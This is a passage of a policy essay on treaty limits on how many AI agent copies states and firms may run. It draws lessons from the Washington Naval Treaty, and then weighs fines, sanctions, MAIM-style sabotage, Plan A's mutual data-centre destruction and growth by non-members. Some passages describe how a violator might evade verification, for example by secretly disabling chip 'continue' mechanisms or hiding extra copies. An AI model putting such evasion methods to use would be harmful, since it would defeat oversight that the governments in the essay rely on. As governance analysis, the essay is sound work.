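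In return for accepting a smaller fleet, Japan got an agreement that it, the United States and Britain would not build new bases or strengthen existing ones on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. In a war with Japan, the American fleet would have to cross most of the Pacific without a strong base at the other end, which made Japan's smaller fleet more effective near home. A copy limit with unequal quotas might need a similar side deal, for example on where each state may put its data centres.

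### A decade without new battleships

The treaty required members to tell one another when they laid down a replacement ship and to report its size and main dimensions. It had no inspections or penalties, and little need for them, because a battleship was, as 19FortyFive puts it, "easy to define and hard to hide".

The three largest navies kept the treaty's central promise. Apart from the two ships it allowed Britain, none of them started a new battleship until 1937. They might have built fewer ships even without the treaty, because the US Congress disliked the navy's expansion plans and Britain was cutting its budget. But it's hard to believe that all three would have scrapped so many ships, some nearly finished, without a promise that the others would do the same.

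The members were less careful about the size of each ship. Italy began building its *Littorio*-class battleships in the mid-1930s and claimed that they met the 35,000-ton limit, but they displaced more than 40,000 tons. The United States converted two battlecruisers into aircraft carriers that exceeded the 33,000-ton limit for conversions. It justified the excess with a clause that allowed another 3,000 tons for protection against aircraft and submarines.

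British designers found a gap in how the treaty measured a ship's weight, which left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. They used such water in the layers that protected their new battleships against torpedoes, so part of the protection didn't count as weight. Measuring chips in H100-equivalents similarly leaves out their memory.

France openly exceeded its tonnage limit. The battleship treaty allowed it to build 70,000 tons of new battleships before the treaty expired, but by the end of 1936 it had started four ships with a declared total of about 123,000 tons. When Britain objected, France pointed out that Britain had signed a separate naval agreement with Germany in 1935, which let Germany exceed the limits in the Treaty of Versailles. By then, the battleship treaty was close to expiring and neighboring Germany was rearming.

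Most of this cheating gave a navy somewhat bigger ships than it admitted to. Making a battleship 15% bigger was useful, but it couldn't give Italy a fleet to match Britain's. Hiding an extra battleship would have been much harder.

### The competition moves to cruisers

The treaty counted any new warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. The powers couldn't agree on a limit on the total tonnage of smaller ships. Britain had asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers to protect its empire, while offering the United States 300,000 and Japan 250,000, and neither accepted. Navies could therefore build as many cruisers as they liked within these limits on size and guns.

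The great powers soon started competing to build cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The negotiators had meant 10,000 tons as a maximum, but it became the normal size, and several countries went over it. Japan also noticed that an aircraft carrier counted towards its total only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so it designed the smaller carrier *Ryūjō*. The ship was too small to work well, and Japan later enlarged it.

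In 1927, President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy refused to attend. The United States, Britain and Japan met for six weeks and failed to agree. Britain wanted the limits to allow many light cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. Negotiators of a copy limit could face the same dispute if one state relied on many small models and another on a few large ones.

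The treaty also made carriers more attractive by letting members convert some of the battlecruisers they would otherwise have had to scrap, as the United States and Japan both did. Carriers then decided the main Pacific battles of 1942. The powers had limited carriers too, but much of their effort had gone into capping battleships, which were about to lose their leading role. A limit on copies could likewise become less relevant if a few very capable systems came to matter more than a large number of agents.

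### The London treaty splits Japan's navy

In London in 1930, the powers agreed a new treaty that extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps). The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not join that part of the treaty.

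The treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage was limited to about 60% of the American total, but the Americans promised to delay building some of theirs, which would keep the ratio closer to 70% until the treaty expired. Japan was also allowed 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. The civilian government in Tokyo considered these terms good enough.

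Much of Japan's navy opposed the limits. By 1930, its officers had divided into a "treaty faction" that supported them and a "fleet faction" that wanted to end them. The fleet faction's leader, Katō Kanji, resigned as chief of the naval staff that June, and his allies accused the government of interfering with the emperor's command of the armed forces. In November, an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year. Naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932, and the navy then forced out several leading supporters of the limits.

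Japan meanwhile prepared for a time without limits, a strategy known as hedging. It armed its *Mogami*-class ships with 6.1-inch guns, so they counted as light cruisers, but designed them to take 8-inch guns, which it fitted in 1939 and 1940. It also built support ships that its yards could convert into aircraft carriers. Much of this preparation kept to the wording of the treaties, although the cruisers weighed more than Japan had declared. Under a copy limit, a state could hedge by building data centres for permitted work and writing the software to fill them with agents later.

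### Two years' notice

In talks in 1934, Japan demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, but both refused. On 29 December, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Notice from any one member ended the treaty for all of them, but only after two years and not before the end of 1936. Japan therefore left on the earliest date the treaty allowed.

Britain, the United States and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936 without Japan or Italy. It dropped the caps on total tonnage and limited only the size and guns of individual ships. The copy held by the National Library of New Zealand shows a maximum of 23,000 tons for an aircraft carrier, down from 27,000. Battleships could still displace up to 35,000 tons, but their guns could not exceed 14 inches.

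The three governments knew that outsiders might build larger ships, so the treaty included ways to raise its limits. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if Japan or Italy refused to accept it by April 1937, and Japan refused. Another provision, often called an escalator clause, let members exceed the treaty's limits if a non-member did so first. Members that used it had to tell the others how far they meant to go and try to keep the increase small.

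In 1938, Japan wouldn't say whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons. The treaty's members assumed that it was, and raised their limit to 45,000. Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. The escalator clause let the members respond without abandoning the treaty, but they didn't know how far to raise the limit.

A copy limit could include a similar clause. If one state doubled its copies, the others could double theirs and return to the old number when the violator did. They could do this much faster than a navy could build ships, provided they had spare chips. But the clause would work badly if inspectors knew that a violator was running too many copies but couldn't tell how many. The other states would fall behind if the estimate was too low and could start a race themselves if it was too high.

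### Why did Japan leave?

Resentment of the 5:5:3 ratio helps to explain why the treaty had enemies in Japan, but not why they won when they did. The ratio for battleships was the same in 1934 as in 1922, when Japan had accepted it. Many Japanese saw it as an insult that marked their country as a second-class power, and naval officers thought it made defence impossible. The fleet faction could use this grievance against any government that kept the treaty. But Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought the ratio suited Japan because it restrained the richer Americans.

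A second explanation is domestic politics. In *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (2023), which draws lessons from the treaty for today's nuclear powers, Maurer and Maurer attribute the Washington agreement to political conditions inside the great powers that no longer hold (quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tripartite Arms Control*). Japan fits this explanation well. In 1922, a navy minister with enough authority to overrule his critics supported the treaty. By 1934, assassins had killed two prime ministers and the navy had removed many of the officers who might have defended the treaty.

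Japan's aims may also have changed before its politics did. The National Interest's *A New Washington Naval Conference* traces Japan's exit from the treaty to events in China. Chiang Kai-shek's nationalists threatened Japan's position there when they united the country, and Japan occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931. To expand in China by force, Japan needed a navy that could keep the United States from interfering, and the treaty had become an obstacle. On this view, a ratio of 70% would only have delayed the exit.

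The timing favours the second and third explanations, which are hard to separate because the people who took over Japan's politics often wanted an empire too. The ratio still helped them. A state might likewise keep an unequal quota on AI copies for years, then leave after a change of government, even if no other member has cheated and the technology hasn't changed.

### How copies differ from battleships

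| | Battleships | AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Rivals could see ships under construction and in harbour | Inspectors can see data centres, but not how many copies run inside |
| Time to add more | About four years | Minutes to hours if chips are available |
| Number of parties | Five navies | A few leading states, but many firms and chip owners |
| Civilian value | Almost none | High |
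| Substitutes | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers | Faster copies and larger models |

Battleships differ from AI agents most in how long they take to produce. Britain laid down its first new battleship on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington treaty expired, and needed almost four years to complete it. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, nearly seven years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The treaty had also made building new battleships slower, because factories that made heavy armour had shrunk or closed. Britain had to order some of its armour from Czechoslovakia in the late 1930s.

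An owner with idle chips could multiply its copies within a day. If a state gave two years' notice that it would leave a copy limit, its rivals would have time to prepare, but nothing would physically stop it from starting the copies on the first day. The naval powers were protected by the time it took to produce steel and build ships in shipyards. The closest equivalent for AI is the time needed to make chips and build data centres, so a cap on hardware resembles the naval treaty more than a cap on running copies does.

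The naval treaty was also easier to keep because battleships had no civilian value. Governments saved money by not building them, whereas firms and states lose output if they don't run useful copies of AI agents. In Gan's example, if the savings added 0.5 to each state's payoff from complying, a 9% chance of timely detection would be enough to deter a violation, down from 32%.

The treaty banned peacetime preparations for converting merchant ships into warships, except for strengthening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. This rule was workable because a converted merchant ship was still much weaker than a battleship. AI chips, however, need no conversion, and the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions during the day and run a military agent at night.

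The small number of major owners makes a limit on AI copies look more workable. The naval treaty's five signatories owned nearly all the world's modern battleships, and today the five largest owners hold about 71% of AI computing capacity. These owners are companies, though, so states would have to enforce the limit at home as well as against one another. Chips are also much easier to pass on to outsiders than battleships. The treaty forbade members to transfer warships to foreign navies and applied its size limits to ships they built for other countries. A copy limit would need similar rules for chips, and probably for rented computing.

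### What writers on AI take from the treaty

In their draft agreement on superintelligence, Scher and colleagues cite the treaty's list of named ships as a precedent. Such a list leaves little room for argument about what each state must give up. Diplomats could name large data centres in the same way, but they would have to track the chips inside by serial number, because an owner can move chips to a new building.

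The Washington treaty plays a larger part in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which studies how a cap on computing power for training might end. Finke recommends a five-year cap, with the right to withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would drop the right to withdraw, partly because of the Washington treaty's "relative success".

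The precedent supports only part of this, because the treaty is better evidence for a fixed term than for an agreement that nobody can leave. No member could end the treaty before the end of 1936, and a member could suspend its obligations only during a war, which may have helped the treaty last. But Japan left as soon as it could, and it didn't have to give a reason. Finke also says Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but it did so less than 13 years after the signing.

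Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, makes the broader claim that past arms control succeeded only between equals. The Washington treaty is a counterexample, at least for its first twelve years, since Japan accepted 60% of the American total and France and Italy about a third each. But Japan eventually demanded equality and left when it didn't get it, which gives the claim some support. States could therefore agree to unequal limits on copying AI agents, but those with smaller quotas may not accept them forever.

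### Can a treaty count and cap a general-purpose technology?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that arms control is the wrong approach to AI. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the article in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology that makes a whole economy and army more capable. One model can write a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design proteins in a single day, and an inspector who counted the equipment would see no change.

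They argue that states now compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which are suitable for inspections or ceilings. They also expect China to cheat while American courts force American companies to comply. They would rather keep chips and chipmaking machines away from China and develop AI as fast as possible at home. According to a note at the end, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section that sets out the count-and-cap argument, and the two authors edited it.

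The argument is strong against a ban on particular uses, because inspectors who count chips can't tell whether an agent is helping a lawyer or a hacker. It is much weaker against a cap on the chips themselves, which doesn't depend on what the agents do. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require data centre owners to hand over records of how they used the chips. Negotiators can also count capacity in H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft by Scher and colleagues puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents exempts most households.

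Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal depends on controlling chips. If the United States can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it should be able to count many of them for a treaty. They could answer that a treaty requires China's cooperation and export controls don't. But they admit that today's controls leak badly, and if China joined a treaty, it would at least have to let inspectors in.

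Daley doesn't think visible data centres are enough. He cites the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They banned only the tests they could detect without inspections, so underground tests stayed legal. Daley therefore prefers an agreement that states will warn each other about large training runs, because it is easier to reach than a cap. A comparable agreement for copies might require states to declare how many chips run agents, with no upper limit. This would reduce surprises but let the number of copies grow.

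The objection is also right that limiting AI would do more civilian harm than limiting battleships did. Battleships were built only for war, and the naval powers could cap them without restricting steel, shipyards or most merchant shipping. AI has no separate military product to cap, so a limit on chips would restrict hospitals and software firms along with armies. Governments would have to fear large numbers of AI copies enough to accept that harm.

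Dodge and Hochberg cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties as historical evidence. They leave out the naval treaties, which don't fit very well with their contrast between law-abiding democracies and cheating dictatorships, since France openly exceeded its total and the United States stretched the rules for its carriers. Versailles also shows little about whether states can count weapons, because the other powers knew Germany was breaking the treaty and didn't stop it. Dodge and Hochberg attribute this to a lack of political will, which could ruin an AI agreement even if inspectors counted every chip.

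## Which penalties could make breaking the limit unprofitable?

Germany kept violating the Treaty of Versailles partly because the other powers knew about the violations and didn't punish them. A copy limit needs penalties that outweigh what a violator gains by breaking it. If a violator might escape punishment, the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it has to exceed that gain.

The chance of punishment depends on whether inspectors catch the violation and whether anyone acts on it. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a violation in time, and the other parties have a 40% chance of punishing one that is caught, the violator faces a 32% chance of punishment. The penalty also has to arrive before the extra copies make the violator too strong or too important to punish.

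### What a 3% fine can deter

The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a firm with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion. If the firm has a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $750 million, which would deter it only if it expected to gain less than that from breaking the limit. A firm that expected to make $2 billion from extra copies would run them despite the fine.

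A regulator could deter more by taking the gain as well as imposing the fine.

| Chance of getting caught | Largest gain a $1.5 billion fine deters | The same, if the regulator also takes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.15 billion | $0.17 billion |
| 50% | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 90% | $1.35 billion | $13.5 billion |

Confiscating what a firm gained by breaking the limit makes a large difference only if the firm is likely to get caught. Confiscation is also harder when the gain isn't money. A court can order a firm to hand over its profits, but the firm's researchers would still know what the extra copies discovered.

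Delay weakens a fine. Suppose a firm can double its money every year by investing it in AI. A $1.5 billion fine due in two years then costs it the equivalent of $375 million today, and a 50% chance of paying that fine deters only violations that would gain the firm less than about $190 million today. A fine set as a share of turnover could make up for the delay if the firm's turnover also doubled every year. But a firm that used its extra copies for research might not have sold anything new within those two years.

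### Laws already on the books

The EU's AI Act doesn't limit how many copies a firm may run. Its rules for all general-purpose models require technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission has been able to fine providers who break these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is higher for prohibited practices such as social scoring, at 7% of turnover or €35 million. If lawmakers made breaking a copy limit a prohibited practice, the maximum fine in the example would rise to $3.5 billion.

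The Commission's AI Office began enforcement in late August by sending its first formal requests for information, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned how providers test, secure and monitor their models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to the Mondaq article, providers risk fines for misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information isn't good enough. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any fine on a model provider under these powers. That pace isn't unusual for a regulator, but an owner with idle chips could multiply its copies in a day.

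American state laws set much smaller fines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law limits the number of copies of an AI agent. If a firm had a 50% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine would deter only violations that gained it less than $500,000, and a firm with $50 billion in annual turnover takes in that much in about five minutes. To deter such a firm, a copy limit would have to treat each day or each extra copy as a separate violation.

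The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, has no fines, and cannot be enforced in court. Six technology executives signed it with President Donald Trump in September 2026, committing their companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might still find a breach, and publicity could drive away the company's customers or make Congress more willing to pass a law.

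### Hitting a firm where it hurts

A ban from the market can cost a firm much more than a fine. For a firm with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest EU fine is 3% of turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. Losing its licence to operate for a month would cost it nearly three times as much revenue. But the EU can restrict access only to its own market. If a quarter of the firm's turnover came from there, an EU ban would have to last 44 days for the lost revenue to equal the fine.

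Banning a firm from selling AI services could make it easier for the firm to break the limit, because it could use the chips that had served its customers to run more agents internally. A licence would therefore have to cover running the copies as well as selling their work. Governments may also hesitate to suspend a company that hospitals, banks and their own armies depend on. They could make the threat of suspension more believable by arranging in advance for another provider to take over the company's customers.

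Cutting off a firm's supply of new chips works slowly, because the firm can keep running the chips it already has. If it had planned to double its chips within a year, it would end the year with half as many as it expected. If the firm rents chips, the government could cut it off at once by ordering cloud companies to stop serving it, much as it can order banks to freeze an account. That order wouldn't affect a firm that owns its data centres, so the government would have to cut off their power or seize them.

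Outside audits increase a violator's chance of getting caught. Raising that chance from 10% to 50% deters as much as making the fine five times as large, and may be politically easier. But a firm that chooses and pays its own auditor could look for a lenient one. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee from the firm.

Personal liability deters executives who would risk their shareholders' money. Since 2002, American law has required the heads of listed companies to certify their financial reports, with up to 10 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false one and up to 20 for doing so wilfully. A copy limit could likewise require them to certify each month how many of their chips run agents. Few executives would accept a 50% chance of prison to increase their company's profits, even if they might accept the same chance of the company paying $1.5 billion.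 The threat would be weaker for a founder who expected to control the most powerful company in the world before the trial began.

### What a state stands to lose

No court can jail a government for breaking a treaty, so the other members have to impose the penalties. The inspection game described earlier shows how severe these must be. In Gan's example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 3.2 if it alone breaks the treaty and isn't caught. In another version, the payoff for breaking it alone is raised to 10.

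| What the others do if they catch the violator in time | What the violator is left with | Chance of punishment needed if the prize is 3.2 | Chance needed if the prize is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the limit at no further cost to the violator | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Restore it and destroy chips worth 0.5 to the violator | 2.0 | 58% | 94% |
| Leave the limit too | 1.0 | 32% | 83% |
| Leave it and impose sanctions worth 1 | 0 | 22% | 75% |

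The first row shows why stopping a violation isn't enough. A violator loses nothing by trying if getting caught leaves it no worse off than complying would have.

If one state breaks the limit, the others could leave it too, which is called reciprocal exit. This needs no new institutions and can begin within a day if they have spare chips. But it ends the restraint that the treaty was meant to protect, and as Gan's model showed, a state that fears a race enough may not carry out its threat to leave. Sanctions could hurt the violator without adding copies.

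Economic sanctions have a mixed record. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007) examined 204 episodes since the First World War and judged 34% at least partly successful. About half succeeded when the goal was a modest change in policy, but only about a fifth when it was to stop a military adventure. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes that an earlier edition had counted among 115 cases. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

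These figures may understate how well sanctions deter. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that targets often give in when sanctions are only threatened, and such cases are easy to miss. But threats may work less well on a state that thinks extra copies could win it lasting dominance, because its stakes would be closer to those of a military adventure than a tariff change.

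Sanctions can also arrive late even when a treaty makes them easy to impose. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, any remaining party could restore the United Nations' sanctions on Iran within about 30 days, and no other power could veto this. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, six years after Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. The United States had left the deal long before then, and the Europeans had spent years trying to save it. A treaty limiting copies could include the same mechanism, but its members would have to use it much sooner.

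Chip sanctions against a state, like those against a firm, don't affect the chips it already has. Smugglers can also weaken the sanctions, as they have in China.

Chips that stop working without regular renewal would deprive a violator of the copies it already runs. Under Plan A, American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States, according to Davidson's article for Forethought. To punish a violation, a state would only have to stop sending messages. This is less violent than attacking the chips, so a violator has more reason to expect it. However, the violator could stop sending its own messages in return. If it had secretly disabled the mechanism in its chips, withholding messages would achieve nothing, and other states might have to use force.

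### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argued that countries in the AI race already face the threat of force. They expect that any great power would try to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project rather than let the rival use it to gain lasting dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that nuclear powers threaten.

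States would first spy on one another's AI projects. If they saw something alarming, they could begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop. The paper recommends that states explain these steps in advance, discuss which activities would trigger them, and gradually add inspections.

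Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state using MAIM would disable a dangerous project before it was finished. That state wouldn't need missiles that could survive a first strike, and its threat could work even if the victim never found out who was responsible.

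MAIM's main example of a forbidden activity comes close to a copy limit. Hendrycks would forbid running thousands of AI systems that do AI research with no human involvement. A state could therefore run as many copies as it liked for other work.

### When would the saboteur strike?

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. Automated AI research has no such trigger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares it to salami slicing, in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. At Anthropic, for example, the share of AI research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A rival that wanted to strike before the research became fully automatic would have had trouble deciding when to do it.

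Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The example is not a close match, because everyone would notice if the power grid went down, while the owner of a research fleet that grows more independent every month has many chances to claim that nothing important has changed.

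The two sides also disagree about how quickly fully automated research could produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the critics, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and add that inspections would let states agree on an earlier trigger for sabotage if necessary. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to allow inspections, but a state may not know when to carry out the threat without them.

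A copy limit would avoid much of this. Its inspections would begin when the treaty did, and members could agree on a number of chips instead of a level of independence. MIRI recommends earlier triggers that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. This would give up some of the benefits of AI, which MAIM is meant to preserve.

### How much damage would it take?

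Sabotage might only delay an AI project. If a training run goes wrong, the developer can return to the last saved version of the model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips differ in make and owner, and operators could cut the power before an attack spread to all of them. In war games that MIRI cites, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development without stopping it.

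Copying is harder to sabotage than training. The violator already has a finished model and can keep the files in many places, so the attacker has to disable the chips or their power supply. An attack that destroyed 11% of the chips would leave 89% of the copies running and, by the square-root rule, slow research by about 6%. If the violator could double its chips every six months, it would replace the losses in a month.

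A larger attack could undo a violation entirely. Suppose a state was allowed to run agents on 10% of its chips and secretly used all of them. If its rivals destroyed 90% of the chips, it would be back to its permitted number of copies and have no chips left for anything else. If its chip factories survived and its stock doubled every six months, it would need about 20 months to rebuild. Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because leading data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. But destroying 90% of a great power's AI chips would mean attacking many sites in its territory.

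Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a more basic objection, which is that a state loses its AI project whether it stops or gets sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. The first row of the table shows the same problem for copy limits. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the saboteurs can keep escalating, and that protecting a project against attack diverts money from research. They also think MAIM would be useful even if it only pushed states towards less dangerous methods. Escalation and spending on defence would make a violator lose more than the project, but the table suggests the extra loss has to be large. With a prize of 10, destroying chips worth 0.5 would deter a state only if it saw a 94% chance of punishment.

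### Could sabotage start a war?

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, in which a state convinces its rival that the forbidden project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, in which it threatens to harm the rival even if the project succeeds. Denial is usually less likely to lead to war. But if sabotage can't reliably stop the project, MIRI argues, states will have to threaten targets beyond AI, which is much more dangerous.

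A state must also be willing to carry out its threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that most past sabotage happened during wars and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. It also says that AI projects must be protected well enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them.

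Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage even without MAIM, and that clear warnings would make a mistaken attack less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, finding that both deterrence and an open race raise the risk of escalation. It adds that a deterrence regime would probably be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

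The defence is most convincing if the alternative is a race that one side could win outright, and less so for an ordinary breach of a copy limit. If a state ran 10% more copies than its quota, an attack on its data centres would be far more dangerous than the extra copies. Members would need smaller penalties for small breaches, such as lower quotas the following year or a temporary shutdown of one data centre, and could keep the threat of force for a breach that might let one side win outright.

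### Data centres as hostages

Plan A makes the chips much easier to destroy. Besides requiring "continue" messages, it puts nearly all of each country's data centres within the other's reach. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and could expect to lose its own in return. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and thezvi describes it as a version of MAIM.

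Davidson worries most about whether any state would actually punish a violator. Nuclear deterrence is meant to keep a nuclear power from attacking first by making it fear retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear could keep a state from punishing a violator. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or it could keep its own and join the race.

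A violator might lose more than data centres. If it still had working chip factories, it could soon replace its chips, and if it had billions of robots, it could soon replace the factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in zones that the other side can destroy. Davidson concludes that destroying those zones would wipe out most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

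The two countries wouldn't suffer equally either. In Davidson's account, the United States has 35% of the world's computing capacity in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The United States has 80% of the stored chips and China has 8%. After mutual destruction, the United States would therefore have ten times China's computing capacity, up from less than twice. China would have a strong reason not to punish an American violation, while the United States might be tempted to accuse China of one.

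In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks such exposed data centres could make both sides less patient. Nuclear powers can wait out a false alarm because some of their weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive an attack. A country that expects to lose its data centres within hours has a reason to strike first, seize them or use them in a last rush to build superintelligence.

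To make the threat believable, Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation, without human approval. That would remove the temptation to back down, but it would make false alarms catastrophic. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of wrongly flagging an honest operator within a year, as calculated in an earlier section. Automatic penalties would be much safer if they were reversible, such as a one-day shutdown that ended once the operator had explained the discrepancy.

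### Who decides that someone has cheated?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes at length how each side could destroy the other's chips, but not how they would settle a disagreement before that. In the plan's example, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and yell at each other until both agree to a ban. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce a different result than a raw contest of power would.

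The critic also fears that a state could use an ambiguous breach as a pretext. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by having both sides lose them. Radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, but experts might argue for weeks about whether an AI project was dangerous. Governments that foresaw this risk might refuse to sign.

One of the plan's creators replies that the team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thinks open research and governments' ability to destroy each other's chips would be better than today's situation, even if governments had to settle each case as it came up. That may be true once the deal exists, but he doesn't address the worry that governments won't put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing the rules.

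Members would have less to argue about if a copy limit counted chips. They could settle in advance how many chips may run agents, how large a discrepancy requires an explanation, and how long the operator has to provide one. They would still disagree about faulty meters and incomplete records, and a violator could drag out the argument while its copies kept working. If chips ran on licences that expired after a month, and stopped unless inspectors had accepted the operator's records, the operator would have a reason to settle the dispute quickly. Members would also need a neutral panel that could extend the licence, because otherwise a hostile inspector could shut down an honest state's chips by refusing to accept its records.

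## What happens if only some actors accept the limit?

Penalties for breaking a copy limit don't apply to non-members. Whether a non-member overtakes the members depends on how fast it can grow and what members can withhold from it.

### From 5% of the copies to half

Suppose non-members' copies grow at a yearly rate *g_u* (*u* for unrestrained) and members' copies at *g_c* (*c* for constrained). If *r*₀ is today's ratio of non-members' copies to members' copies, the ratio after *t* years is

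*r*₀ × exp((*g_u* − *g_c*)*t*).

If non-members start with 5% of the world's copies, they have one copy for every 19 that members have. If non-members' copies double every year (*g_u* = 0.69) and the number of members' copies stays constant (*g_c* = 0), non-members will have half of all copies after 4.2 years and 90% after 7.4 years.

A looser limit slows this down. If members' quotas rise by 50% a year, non-members need 10.2 years to reach half. But by then members would be running 63 times as many copies as they started with, which would defeat most of the purpose of a limit.

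### What a shortage of chips does to the formula

The formula assumes that non-members can keep doubling their copies. If members control the supply of chips and stop selling to outsiders, non-members can only add copies until the chips they already have are full. After that, their share of copies levels off.

If members may run agents on all their chips, non-members' share of the copies levels off at their share of the world's chips. A tighter limit on members leaves non-members with a larger share of the copies. If non-members own a share *h* of the chips and run agents on all of them, while members run agents on a share *s* of theirs, non-members end up with *h*/(*h* + (1 − *h*)*s*) of the copies.

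| Share of members' chips that may run agents | Non-members own 1% of chips | Non-members own 5% | Non-members own 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% of copies | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 9% | 34% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 84% | 92% |

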